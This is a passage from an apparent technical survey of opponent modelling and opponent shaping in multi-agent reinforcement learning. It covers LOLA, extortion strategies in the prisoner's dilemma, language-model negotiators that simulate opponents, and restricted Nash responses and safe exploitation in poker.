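$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp\big(h(z_t)\cdot l(R_t)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(h(z_t)\cdot l(R_j)/\tau\big)}\right]$$

The functions $h$ and $l$ turn the embedding and a reward total into vectors of the same length, and the product of the two vectors measures how well they match. The sum runs over all the reward totals in a batch, so the loss is small when the embedding matches its own future reward better than it matches the others. The constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from poor ones. Training on the same target with squared error worked noticeably worse in a predator-prey test.

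The full model, MIX, combines this encoder with three others, which predict the opponents' actions, their observations and future states. A gate weights the features of the four embeddings and passes the mixture to the policy. The gate learns from the agent's rewards, like the one in He and colleagues' network, but it weights descriptions of the opponents instead of estimates of each action's value.

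Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues compared MIX with LIAM, with a method that predicts only actions, with one that predicts future states, and with an agent that has no opponent model. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, MIX and LIAM did best. In a game where a prey animal can see only nearby predators, MIX did best, and the future-state method did worse than having no opponent model when the predators hadn't been trained to be diverse. In a foraging game, the future-state method matched MIX against familiar opponents unless they were highly diverse, and it slightly beat MIX in one test against unfamiliar opponents. In a football attack against six scripted opponents, MIX clearly earned the most reward on average over 20 training runs. All the methods generally did worse against opponents they had not trained with.

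The best target depended on the game. When Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues gave the policy only one of the four embeddings, the reward target did best in the predator-prey and foraging games but did poorly in Kuhn poker. The embedding that predicted the opponent's observations, which include its hidden card, slightly beat the full mixture in Kuhn poker. Each of the four did poorly in at least one game. In MIX, each encoder generally accounted for 10% to 45% of the gate's output.

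The reward embedding also contained information about the opponent's identity. A simple classifier given only this embedding could identify the opponent with accuracy well above chance, although nobody had trained the embedding for that purpose. This is good evidence that useful distinctions between agents can emerge without labels, at least when the agent trains against a varied set of opponents.

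MIX takes 5.18 milliseconds per decision and 4.32 hours to train, compared with 1.83 milliseconds and 3.18 hours for the agent with no opponent model. The future-state method took 8.49 hours to train and the action-prediction method 25.58. MIX kept its lead when the other encoders were enlarged to match its size, so a larger network probably doesn't explain the gains. But Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues tuned the basic learning settings on the agent with no opponent model, and acknowledge that tuning them for each method could change the margins. All the opponents had fixed policies, so these tests don't show how well MIX would track an opponent that is learning.

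### Using language models to predict opponents

Large language models have learned a great deal about how people negotiate and compete, so they can make plausible predictions about a new opponent without further training. But they don't necessarily make use of new information about that opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiate 20 times in a row, with a record of every earlier round. Rewards were usually no better in the last five rounds than in the first five.

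Their remedy adapts fictitious play to conversation. Fictitious play counts an opponent's past moves, but negotiators rarely repeat the same sentence, so a second language model reads the earlier negotiations and plays the opponent instead. At each turn, the agent reviews the history, generates five strategies and writes a message for each. It then simulates the rest of the negotiation after each message, with the second model replying as the opponent, and sends the message that led to the highest simulated reward. The second model is instructed to assume the best outcome for the agent when it is uncertain how the opponent would react. This encourages the agent to try strategies it could learn from, an incentive that HBA doesn't provide.

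Liu and colleagues used two games. In one, a seller whose costs are 43 and a buyer who can pay up to 63 bargain over a price. In the other, two players trade two resources. Each player starts with 25 units of the resource it values at 0.5 per unit and 5 units of the one it values at 2.5, and the players' valuations are reversed, so both can gain by trading. The baselines included plain prompting, a longer thinking process, choosing among five messages with an evaluation model, and imagining the whole negotiation in a single response. Another baseline was a version of the method that wrote the five messages without first planning different strategies.

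The table shows the gain over plain prompting for three models, with the best gain from any other method in brackets. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit.

| Model | Buyer | Seller | Trading, moving first | Trading, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 (2.0) | 2.8 (2.8) | 30.7 (28.0) | 1.9 (1.6) |
| Qwen3 | 10.0 (4.1) | 18.5 (18.1) | 9.0 (2.0) | 29.7 (26.1) |
| Llama 3.3 | 4.8 (0.3) | 14.7 (10.6) | 13.3 (6.0) | 6.1 (10.3) |

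Opponent simulation came first in eleven of the twelve cases, but several of its leads are well within the reported uncertainty. As a seller, for example, Claude gained 2.80 ± 2.06 with the full method and 2.78 ± 1.67 without the planned strategies. The evidence for a separate opponent model is stronger when it is compared with imagining both sides in one response, which lowered Claude's result by 11.15 when it moved second in the trading game. Liu and colleagues also found that, as the history grew, simulations with the opponent model more often led to the same choice of message as tests against the real opponent.

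In *SOM*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) think that such predictions are hard to control because the language model does all its reasoning about the opponent at once. Their method, Structured Opponent Modeling, shares its initials with Self-Other Modelling but works differently. It keeps an explicit diagram of how the opponent seems to decide, with arrows from what the agent can observe to beliefs the opponent might hold, and from those beliefs to the opponent's action.

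After each opponent action, a language model generates steps of reasoning that might explain it, and the method adds these steps to the diagram. It merges steps that mean the same thing, counts how often each recurs and deletes the rarest. If the agent's last prediction was right, the method also stores the reasoning behind that prediction as an example. To predict the next action, the language model works through the diagram one step at a time, using similar examples from the same opponent. The agent then uses the prediction to choose its own action.

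In one test game, each player chooses a number from 1 to 100, and the player closest to 80% of the average wins. A player who expects the others to choose 50 should choose slightly below 40, since their own choice also lowers the average. Using GPT-4o, Cao and colleagues compared their method with plain prompting and four other ways of organising a language model's reasoning. Their method won 53% of games on average across the opponents. The next best method, in which the model reasons about what others expect it to do, won 45%. In an auction game where players bid for the water they need to survive, players using these two methods lasted 7.8 and 7.1 rounds, respectively.

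Against an opponent that reasoned step by step in the number game, plain prompting had a prediction error of 43.0% and won 4% of games. A diagram with arrows directly from observations to actions cut the error to 30.4% and raised the win rate to 19%. Adding the opponent's possible beliefs cut the error only to 27.1% but raised the win rate to 51%, so prediction accuracy doesn't fully explain how well the agent played. The complete method had an error of 25.3% and won 61% of games.

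The finished diagram and examples can also help another model. When Cao and colleagues gave the ones GPT-4o built to the much smaller Llama 3 8B, Llama's win rate against the same opponent rose from 7% to 31% without further training. They caution that the arrows show dependencies inferred from observed play, which nobody has verified as the real causes of the opponent's choices.

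## Modelling other agents as learners

An agent can predict another player's next move accurately and still be wrong about later ones, because the other player learns from the agent's own play. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an opponent who mostly plays rock learns to play scissors against an agent that always plays paper. Some researchers therefore want an agent to choose its actions partly for their effect on how the other players learn, an approach they call opponent shaping.

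In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two reinforcement learners that treat each other as part of the environment, rather than as learners, usually end up defecting in every round. Defecting earns each a higher reward against the other's current behaviour, and neither takes into account that its own defections are teaching the other to defect.

### Differentiating through the other agent's next step

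*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known shaping method, LOLA. Earlier work had predicted an opponent's next update and learned a best response to it. LOLA also uses the agent's ability to influence that update.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the numbers that set two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. An ordinary learner follows its gradient, the direction that raises its own payoff fastest. If agent 2 is such a learner, a step of size $\beta$ takes it to

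$$\theta_2' = \theta_2 + \beta\, \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$$

Agent 1 then tries to increase $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2')$, its payoff after agent 2 has taken this step. Since $\theta_2'$ depends on $\theta_1$, the chain rule gives two terms:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2') = \nabla_{\theta_1} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2') + \beta\, \big[\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)\big]\, \nabla_{\theta_2'} V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2')$$

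The first term is the direction agent 1 should move in anticipation of agent 2's step, assuming agent 2 is going to $\theta_2'$ regardless. The second term lets agent 1 steer that step. It multiplies the effect of agent 1's policy on the step by the effect of the step on agent 1's payoff.

Matching pennies is a simple test. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses one if they differ. Let $x$ be player 1's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and $y$ the same for player 2. The expected payoffs are $xy$ and $-xy$, and the only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, where both players choose heads or tails with equal probability.

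Ordinary learners with a step size of 0.1 change $x$ to $x + 0.1y$ and $y$ to $y - 0.1x$. The squared distance from equilibrium, $x^2 + y^2$, becomes

$$(x + 0.1y)^2 + (y - 0.1x)^2 = 1.01\,(x^2 + y^2)$$

The players circle the equilibrium and drift slowly away from it. Suppose instead that each predicts an opponent's step of size 0.5. Player 1 expects $y$ to become $y - 0.5x$, so it tries to increase $x(y - 0.5x) = xy - 0.5x^2$, which has gradient $y - x$. Player 2 expects $x$ to become $x + 0.5y$, and its gradient is $-x - y$. If both still move by 0.1 times their gradients, $x$ becomes $0.9x + 0.1y$ and $y$ becomes $0.9y - 0.1x$. The squared distance is multiplied by $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$ at every step, so the players quickly spiral in to the equilibrium. Each player holds back from exploiting a bias in the other's play because the other would learn to punish it.

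*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes LOLA in this full form. The original version approximates the payoff to first order around the current policies and keeps only the steering part of the correction. In matching pennies, player 1's gradient is then $y - 0.5x$ and the factor is 0.9125, so play still converges, but more slowly. When Foerster and colleagues computed the payoffs exactly in repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents ended up playing the equilibrium 98.8% of the time, while ordinary learners never did.

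### Learning to reciprocate

In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

Steering matters here because an agent that cooperates only after the other cooperates makes cooperation worthwhile for the other. The other's next learning step then moves it towards cooperation, which benefits the first agent. LOLA takes this benefit into account, whereas an ordinary learner ignores it. Pairs of LOLA agents learned policies consistent with tit-for-tat 81% of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, compared with 20.8% and −1.98 for pairs of ordinary learners. When a LOLA agent was paired with an ordinary learner, it averaged −1.28 and its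 partner −1.54, so both did better than a pair of ordinary learners.

Foerster and colleagues also tried to exploit LOLA with an agent that differentiated through LOLA's update. This agent earned −1.17 against LOLA, less than the −1.04 that LOLA earned against a copy of itself. They took this as a sign that LOLA might be stable, but left open whether a method that searched more widely could beat it.

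### What LOLA assumes

LOLA needs the other agent's policy parameters, which a rival has no reason to reveal. Foerster and colleagues therefore tested a version that estimates the parameters from the other agent's moves. They used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. An agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents took were their own colour when they had access to the true parameters, and about 60% when they used estimates.

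The learning step also has to be estimated when no one can compute the payoffs exactly. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that estimating the step biases the result even if the estimate is right on average. Because payoffs are nonlinear in the step, the effects of overestimating and underestimating it by the same amount don't generally cancel out. The paper's upper bound on this bias grows with the noise in the estimates and shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

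Another objection is that LOLA looks only one learning step ahead, so it can't make a sacrifice that pays off after dozens of updates.

LOLA treats the other agent as an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. LOLA agents may also move away from stable points where ordinary learners would settle. *LOQA* (2024) describes a remedy that interpolates between LOLA and a more stable method called look-ahead.

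The mistake does no harm in matching pennies, but it leads to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. A driver who goes straight gains a point from one who swerves, but if both go straight, they lose 100 points each. In tests reported in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each tended to go straight to make the other swerve.

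### Treating each episode as one move

Lu and colleagues propose to treat the whole learning process as a larger game, in which each step is an entire episode of the original game. Before each episode, the agent chooses a policy for it, and its reward is what that policy earns. The opponent then updates its own policy and the next episode begins:

$$\max_\mu \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} V_1(\theta_1^t, \theta_2^t)\right], \qquad \theta_1^{t+1} \sim \mu(\cdot \mid \theta_1^t, \theta_2^t), \qquad \theta_2^{t+1} = f(\theta_1^t, \theta_2^t)$$

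Here $\mu$ is the agent's rule for choosing policies and $f$ is the opponent's learning rule. The agent doesn't need a formula for $f$, because it can learn by trial and error how opponents respond. Since it maximises total reward over about 100 episodes, it can also learn to accept lower reward in early episodes in exchange for higher reward later. When two such agents train together, neither has to assume that the other is naive. Lu and colleagues start this training with ordinary learners as partners and gradually replace them with other shaping agents.

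The table shows the average reward per round in the prisoner's dilemma for each row's method against each column's.

| | Model-Free Opponent Shaping | Ordinary learner | LOLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-Free Opponent Shaping | −1.01 | −0.51 | −0.73 |
| Ordinary learner | −2.14 | −1.98 | −1.52 |
| LOLA | −2.09 | −1.30 | −1.09 |

LOLA can be exploited, but this depends on how the exploiter is trained. The score of −0.73 came from training the shaping agent with a genetic algorithm. When it was trained with a standard reinforcement learning method, the shaping agent earned −1.03 and LOLA earned −1.02, which is close to mutual cooperation.

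Lu and colleagues only partly answer the objection about access, because in these small games they let the agent see the opponent's current policy, though not its learning rule. In the Coin Game, the agent saw only past play and still scored 44.26 against an ordinary learner, which scored −24.62.

### Extorting a learner

The ordinary learner scores −2.14, which is worse than the −2 it could guarantee by always defecting. The shaping agent plays tit-for-tat until the learner cooperates, then alternates between outright defection and a policy that resembles extortion, a kind of strategy William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012.

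Extortion is easiest to see in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 5/7 after the other player cooperates and never after it defects. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$ in each round, the long-run averages are

$$\text{other player: } 2 \times \tfrac{5}{7}q - q = \tfrac{3}{7}q, \qquad \text{extorter: } 2q - \tfrac{5}{7}q = \tfrac{9}{7}q$$

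The other player's best response to the extorter's policy is to always cooperate, even though the extorter then earns three times as much. A learner that follows its own gradient will therefore move towards full cooperation and stay there, without the extorter having to deceive it.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, found that agents trained to shape ordinary learners develop extortion even if they start by always defecting. Two extorters then trained against each other both became cooperative. The example suggests that this happens because each can gain by cooperating more. Two players using the 5/7 strategy would soon stop cooperating, because each returns only five in seven of the other's acts of cooperation, but either could earn 3/7 of a point a round by always cooperating.

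Groups of only shaping agents didn't escape mutual defection, because none of them saw another agent learn from one episode to the next. Adding ordinary learners led the shaping agents to cooperate with each other. Shaping agents earn more by moving from defection to extortion when they play ordinary learners, and by moving from extortion to cooperation when they play each other.

Meulemans and colleagues explain LOLA's success in the same way. LOLA simulates an ordinary learner that starts from the real opponent's current policy. When LOLA looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still resembles the opponent, which is also a shaping agent, so the two LOLA agents learn to cooperate. When it looks 20 steps ahead, the simulated learner moves far from that policy, and LOLA learns to extort.

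The training rule also affects whether agents cooperate. When Meulemans and colleagues applied Lu and colleagues' rule to recurrent networks that read long histories of play, the whole mixed group ended up defecting. They attribute this to the rule giving too much weight to the current episode. Ordinary learners update on a batch of games played in parallel, so an action in one game affects later episodes of every game in the batch. Meulemans and colleagues' own rule accounts for this, and agents trained with it cooperated with one another and extorted the ordinary learners.

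### Inferring the other player during a game

In these mixed groups, a designer still decides which agents learn quickly and which ones shape them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) removes this division by using sequence models, networks that read the whole history of a game and can adapt to it without changing their weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. Each agent learns quickly within a game, while training slowly changes its weights across games.

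Each agent played games of 100 rounds, half of them against another learning agent and half against a fixed player with five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating. The agents were not told which kind of player they faced. Weis and colleagues trained them with two methods, the standard advantage actor-critic and Predictive Policy Improvement. In the second, the sequence model learns to predict actions, observations and rewards, then simulates future rounds to find better actions. With both methods, the agents learned to cooperate with one another.

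To find out why, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. They first trained an agent only against the fixed players, and it learned to work out a good response to each during the game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a second agent against it, which learned to extort the first by exploiting its readiness to adapt. In the third stage, they trained two extorters against each other. Each drew the other towards cooperation during the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change. The mixed pool combines these pressures in a single training run.

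Weis and colleagues also tried two changes to the mixed pool. In one, they gave the agent the fixed player's probabilities at the start of the game, or a signal that it was facing another learner, so it no longer had to infer whom it faced. In the other, they removed the fixed players. Both changes led to mutual defection, which supports the claim that cooperation depends on having to infer the other player's strategy. The second result is slightly harder to interpret for Predictive Policy Improvement, because they also changed its initial training data from games between fixed players to random moves.

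The third stage was less reliable with actor-critic training, and some runs moved towards cooperation but later fell back into defection. In the second stage, the extorter earned about 1.25 points a round with actor-critic training but only about 0.9 with Predictive Policy Improvement, slightly less than the 1 point it would get from mutual cooperation. Weis and colleagues suggest that large language models could learn to cooperate in the same way, because they already learn in context and are trained on varied data. But the experiments tested only small recurrent networks in the prisoner's dilemma.

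### Shaping language models

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested shaping on a language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. One copy, an ordinary learner, updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes, so it could learn from how its opponent changed. The shaper's prompt gave the last round's moves and a count of how often each outcome had occurred so far.

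After training, each pair played 100 games. The table shows each pair's average rewards per round, alongside those of two ordinary learners trained together. In the stag hunt, two hunters earn the most if both hunt a stag, but each can catch a hare alone for a smaller, safer reward. In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the shaper received its highest reward when both players cooperated.

| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
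|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | −0.03, 0.03 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00, 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30, 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Modified prisoner's dilemma | 1.00, 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper exploited its opponent almost completely in the first two games. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated just enough to keep the opponent cooperating, then slowly cooperated even less. In the stag hunt, the same method helped both players. Ordinary learners settled on hunting hares in 90% of runs, while the shaper led its opponent to hunt stags every time. Garcia Segura and colleagues also gave an ordinary learner a summary of past play, but it still didn't shape its opponent, so the shaper's advantage doesn't come only from having more information.

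Each move was a single token and the models couldn't exchange messages, so the experiments don't show whether negotiation would make shaping easier or harder. The opponents were also ordinary learners, the kind that other shaping methods extort most easily.

### Paying other agents

A shaping agent usually influences other agents through its actions in the game, which may mean giving up some of its own reward to teach them something. If it can reward them directly, it can influence them without changing its own policy. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives each agent an incentive function, a neural network that sets how much reward the agent gives every other agent for its latest action. The incentive function is in effect a learned reward model for the other agents.

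The agents first play a game, and each recipient updates its policy using its own rewards plus any payments. They then play again with the new policies, and the payer adjusts its incentive function according to how well it did in the second game. If $\phi$ are the parameters of the incentive function and $\theta_2'$ is the recipient's updated policy, the payer follows

$$\nabla_\phi V_1 = (\nabla_\phi\, \theta_2')\, \nabla_{\theta_2'} V_1$$

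minus the gradient of a cost for the payments. This resembles LOLA's steering term, with payments in place of the agent's policy. But the payer waits for the recipient to update before measuring the effect, whereas LOLA relies on a prediction.

Yang and colleagues tested this in a game called Escape Room. In the two-player version, one player must lose 1 point by pulling a lever so that the other can leave through a door and earn 10. If the players can't give each other points, neither has a reason to pull the lever. If the player who leaves gives the other 1.5 points, they end with 8.5 and 0.5. Agents with incentive functions consistently came close to the best possible total of 9. A version that estimated the other agent's policy from its behaviour also solved the game, but learned more slowly. Ordinary learners that could give points as an extra action succeeded only in some runs, because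 giving points affects the recipient's behaviour in later games and these learners only credit actions with rewards from the same game.

In a larger game called Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent clears waste from a river. One agent learned to clean while the other harvested nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. At first, the harvester gave much larger rewards for successful cleaning than for firing the cleaning beam and missing. Later it rewarded misses too, probably because the cleaner no longer missed and the harvester no longer needed to distinguish the two.

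Agents can also use incentives to exploit others. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents with incentive functions learned to cooperate. But when Yang and colleagues paired one with an ordinary learner, it rewarded the learner for cooperating and defected itself, which lowered their combined reward from about −2 to about −3 a round. Agents in these experiments couldn't refuse incentives. Yang and colleagues suggest that a more intelligent agent might accept only some incentives, depending on how the agent offering them behaves.

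## Playing safe strategies and trusting a model only partly

Shaping agents could extort ordinary learners because those learners adapted to whatever the other player did. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent can avoid this danger by playing an equilibrium strategy and never adapting. It needs no model of its opponent, and the opponent gains nothing by deceiving it or learning its strategy in advance. In equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best response, so it can't raise its payoff by changing strategy, and in a zero-sum game the agent's payoff falls only when the opponent's rises.

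*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) compared this approach with exploitation in two-player limit Texas hold'em. The researchers watched seven poker programs play, modelled each from the frequencies of its actions, and computed a best response to each model. They also computed an approximate equilibrium strategy. Results are given in millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of a small bet. A player who folds every hand loses 750 millibets per hand.

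The equilibrium strategy beat all seven programs, by between 17 and 123 millibets. It won only 93 against A60, a badly flawed program, whereas the best response to A60 won 2,170. But that best response lost to each of the other six programs, by between 305 and 701, and the best responses to those six all lost to A60. In each of these mismatches, an agent would have done much better playing the equilibrium strategy, which needs no opponent model.

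Full poker was too large to solve, so Johanson and colleagues worked in a simplified version that treats similar hands as identical. The guarantee is therefore only approximate in the real game, and a policy trained by self-play to be near an equilibrium may still have weaknesses that an attacker can find.

### Where the guarantee ends

An equilibrium strategy can fail when payoffs don't sum to zero, as with the two drivers on a narrow road. It can also fail in a zero-sum game with three players, because two of them can form a coalition against the third. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, note that a method for finding equilibria has still produced a strong three-player poker program, though no theory explains why.

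The alternative is a maximin strategy, which has the best worst-case payoff. In two-player zero-sum games this is the same as an equilibrium strategy. In other games it can be far too cautious, because it guards against opponents who would hurt the agent even at their own expense. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a compromise. The agent assumes that its opponent will do as much harm as possible with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise play a best response. It then plays a best response to that mixture.

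The game of chicken shows how this works. Suppose each driver loses 10 points in a crash instead of 100. If the other driver goes straight with probability $q$, swerving earns $-q$ on average and going straight earns $(1-q) - 10q = 1 - 11q$. The two are equal at $q = 0.1$, so in the mixed equilibrium both drivers swerve 90% of the time. A harmful driver always goes straight. Once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.1, the other driver goes straight more than 10% of the time, so the agent should always swerve.

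In chicken, the agent's safe strategy is either the equilibrium strategy or the maximin strategy, but in general it can be neither. Ganzfried gives a game in which a defender guards one of three targets. For $\epsilon$ between about 0.31 and 0.57, the defender's safe strategy is to guard the first target 44% of the time, compared with 31% in equilibrium and 61% under maximin. The agent still has to choose $\epsilon$, and computing a safe equilibrium is in general as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium.

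### Trusting a model with probability p

In zero-sum games, Johanson and colleagues' own compromise is the restricted Nash response. They solve a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability $p$ and can otherwise play freely. The agent doesn't know which case it is in. If $\hat\pi_2$ is the model, the agent's strategy solves

$$\max_{\pi_1}\Big[\,p\,V_1(\pi_1, \hat\pi_2) + (1-p)\min_{\pi_2} V_1(\pi_1, \pi_2)\Big]$$

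At $p = 0$ this gives an equilibrium strategy, and at $p = 1$ a best response to the model.

Against the rock-heavy opponent, always playing paper earns 1/4 of a point a round but has an exploitability of 1. Playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 keeps two thirds of that gain, 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and reduces exploitability to 1/3. If the opponent switches to scissors, the agent wins a third of the rounds and loses two thirds, for an average loss of 1/3. If the opponent switches to paper, the agent loses a third of the rounds and ties the rest, which is also an average loss of 1/3.

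The obvious alternative is to toss a biased coin each round to choose between the best response and the equilibrium strategy. If the agent plays paper with probability 1/3 and uniformly otherwise, it also risks 1/3, but it earns only 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. This mixture plays scissors, the worst move against the model, in two rounds out of nine. The restricted response never plays scissors and uses rock to limit its loss if the opponent switches strategy.

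Solving the modified game for every $p$ gives three cases. Below $p = 2/3$, the agent should play uniformly, because the free part of the opponent's play can cancel the bias. At $p = 0.6$, for instance, the model contributes rock in 30% of rounds, and the opponent can choose its other moves so that each comes up a third of the time. Between 2/3 and 8/9, the agent should play rock 1/3 and paper 2/3. Above 8/9, it should always play paper. Always playing paper has a positive expected payoff once $p$ passes 0.8, but until 8/9 the more cautious mix of rock and paper earns more.

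Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response with $p$ above zero does as well against the model as any strategy with the same exploitability or less. In poker, they found that giving up a small amount of winnings against the model could greatly reduce exploitability. Each response took less than a day to compute.

Ganzfried and Sun think the method is too conservative. They argue that an agent that is fairly confident in its model should prepare for opponents close to the model, rather than for one who plays perfectly against the agent. They show that if every probability in the model is off by less than $\delta$, the payoff changes by at most $MN\delta$, where $M$ is the largest possible payoff and $N$ is the number of actions. In rock-paper-scissors, errors below 0.05 can lower the payoff by at most 1 × 3 × 0.05 = 0.15, so always playing paper would still earn at least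 0.10.

One poker result fits this argument. Two of the seven programs came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to one won 75 millibets from the other, compared with 106 for the response designed for that other program. But the bound doesn't help when the opponent has switched strategy or was deceiving the agent from the start, and Ganzfried and Sun list both among the reasons that models fail.

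### Setting trust separately for each decision

A single value of $p$ treats every part of the model as equally reliable. In poker, an agent may have seen its opponent's first action a thousand times and its reply to a late raise only twice. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, the model defaulted to calling wherever there were no observations of the opponent, and the restricted response gave this default the same weight as the rest of the model.

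*Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) shows the damage a poor model can do, using a slightly over-aggressive program called Orange. With a model built from fewer than 100,000 games, raising $p$ made the agent more exploitable and also lowered its winnings against Orange. Even a million games of Orange playing itself were no use, because Orange avoids many situations that a different opponent would create. The model had to come from games against a program that calls or raises at random and never folds, which forces Orange into those situations.

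Their remedy, the data-biased response, sets the trust separately at each decision point $I$. There the opponent plays

$$p_I\,\hat\pi_2(I) + (1-p_I)\,\pi_2(I)$$

where $\pi_2$ is its free strategy and $p_I$ depends on how much data the agent has for that decision. With no data, $p_I$ can be zero, and the agent then prepares for the worst at that point while still exploiting the habits it has seen often. Johanson and Bowling report that the method performs well even with very limited data.

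A model that generalises between situations can also make up for missing data. In *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria and Robust Best-Responses Using Sampling*, Ponsen, de Jong and Lanctot (2011) fitted decision trees to only about 20,000 games of each opponent and fixed their trust in the model at 0.75 for every decision. The resulting strategies won 0.482 small bets a hand from Poki, a rule-based program, compared with 0.191 for an approximate equilibrium strategy. Against Sparbot, which plays close to equilibrium, they won 0.061 compared with 0.046, a difference too small to distinguish from noise.

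### Risking only what the opponent has given away

An agent that accepts a risk of 1/3 of a point per round could lose about 333 points in 1,000 rounds. Safe exploitation, which Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm developed for repeated zero-sum games, rules out such losses. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes the method as tracking how much the agent has gained from the opponent's mistakes and never risking more than that. The agent's expected total for the match therefore can't fall below what equilibrium play guarantees.

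Under this rule, the agent must always play uniformly in rock-paper-scissors. Uniform play averages zero against every opponent, so the rock-heavy opponent's bias gives the agent no profit to risk. Suppose the opponent can also pass, which loses it half a point whatever the agent does. After two passes, the agent has gained a point. It can risk this point on one round of paper, or on three rounds of playing rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3. Against the rock-heavy model, the three mixed rounds would earn an average of 1/2 a point in total, while the single round of paper would earn 1/4.

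An agent can safely risk only what it has gained from its opponent's mistakes, not what it has won by luck. If it risked lucky winnings, it would sometimes play exploitable strategies without having gained anything on average to offset the risk, and a clever opponent could push its expected total below zero. Safe exploitation is therefore most useful in games such as poker, where players can make errors that lose even against an equilibrium strategy.

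### Games too large to search to the end

Computing a restricted response requires solving the whole game, which is impossible for large enough games. Programs for such games usually search a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions they reach. Milec and colleagues point out that earlier methods for exploiting opponents assumed perfect play beyond that depth, so they couldn't plan for mistakes the opponent would make later.

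Their method, Adapting Beyond Depth-limit, stops the search at the same depth but has each player choose one complete strategy for the rest of the game from a short list, called a portfolio. The payoff for each pair of strategies comes from playing them out. In the branch where the opponent has to follow the model, the model replaces the opponent's portfolio, so the agent can account for mistakes the opponent makes later in the game. If the portfolios contained every strategy worth considering, the result would be an exact restricted Nash response. That could require around $10^{25}$ strategies in a medium-sized game of Battleships, so in practice a designer has to choose a few.

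Milec and colleagues first tested Battleships on a two-by-two board with one single-square ship, against an opponent who always fires at the top-left corner last. The agent can win every game by hiding its ship there. The earlier method found this strategy only when it looked three opponent moves ahead, while the new method needed to look only one move ahead. The new method also found the right hiding place on a five-by-five board, in a game with more than $10^{50}$ possible histories.

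They also tested the method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. Against four opponents with simple habits, it earned 2.3, 5, 4.2 and 5 chips a hand, compared with 1, 5, 1 and 3 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 randomly generated opponents, the averages were much closer, at 2.54 and 2.48. The agent's portfolio had only two strategies, one cautious and one aggressive, which was too few for the method to produce an unexploitable strategy even when $p$ was zero. The agent also had the opponent's strategy in advance, so the tests don't show how well it would do with a model learned during play.

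### Letting the evidence set the trust

An agent facing an unfamiliar opponent has to model that opponent during the match while deciding how far to trust the model. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) proposes a method for this called confidence-scheduled restricted responses. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in broad categories of situation, such as holding a pair and facing a raise. Leduc hold'em has 12 such categories, with 30 action frequencies to track.

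The method puts a confidence interval around each frequency. Ordinary intervals would give false alarms if the agent kept checking them, because some would eventually miss the true value by chance. Li and Huang use wider intervals, designed so that, against a fixed opponent, there is at least a 95% chance that all 30 contain their true values throughout the match. The agent acts on a deviation only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. It then models the opponent as an equilibrium player with the smallest deviation the interval allows.

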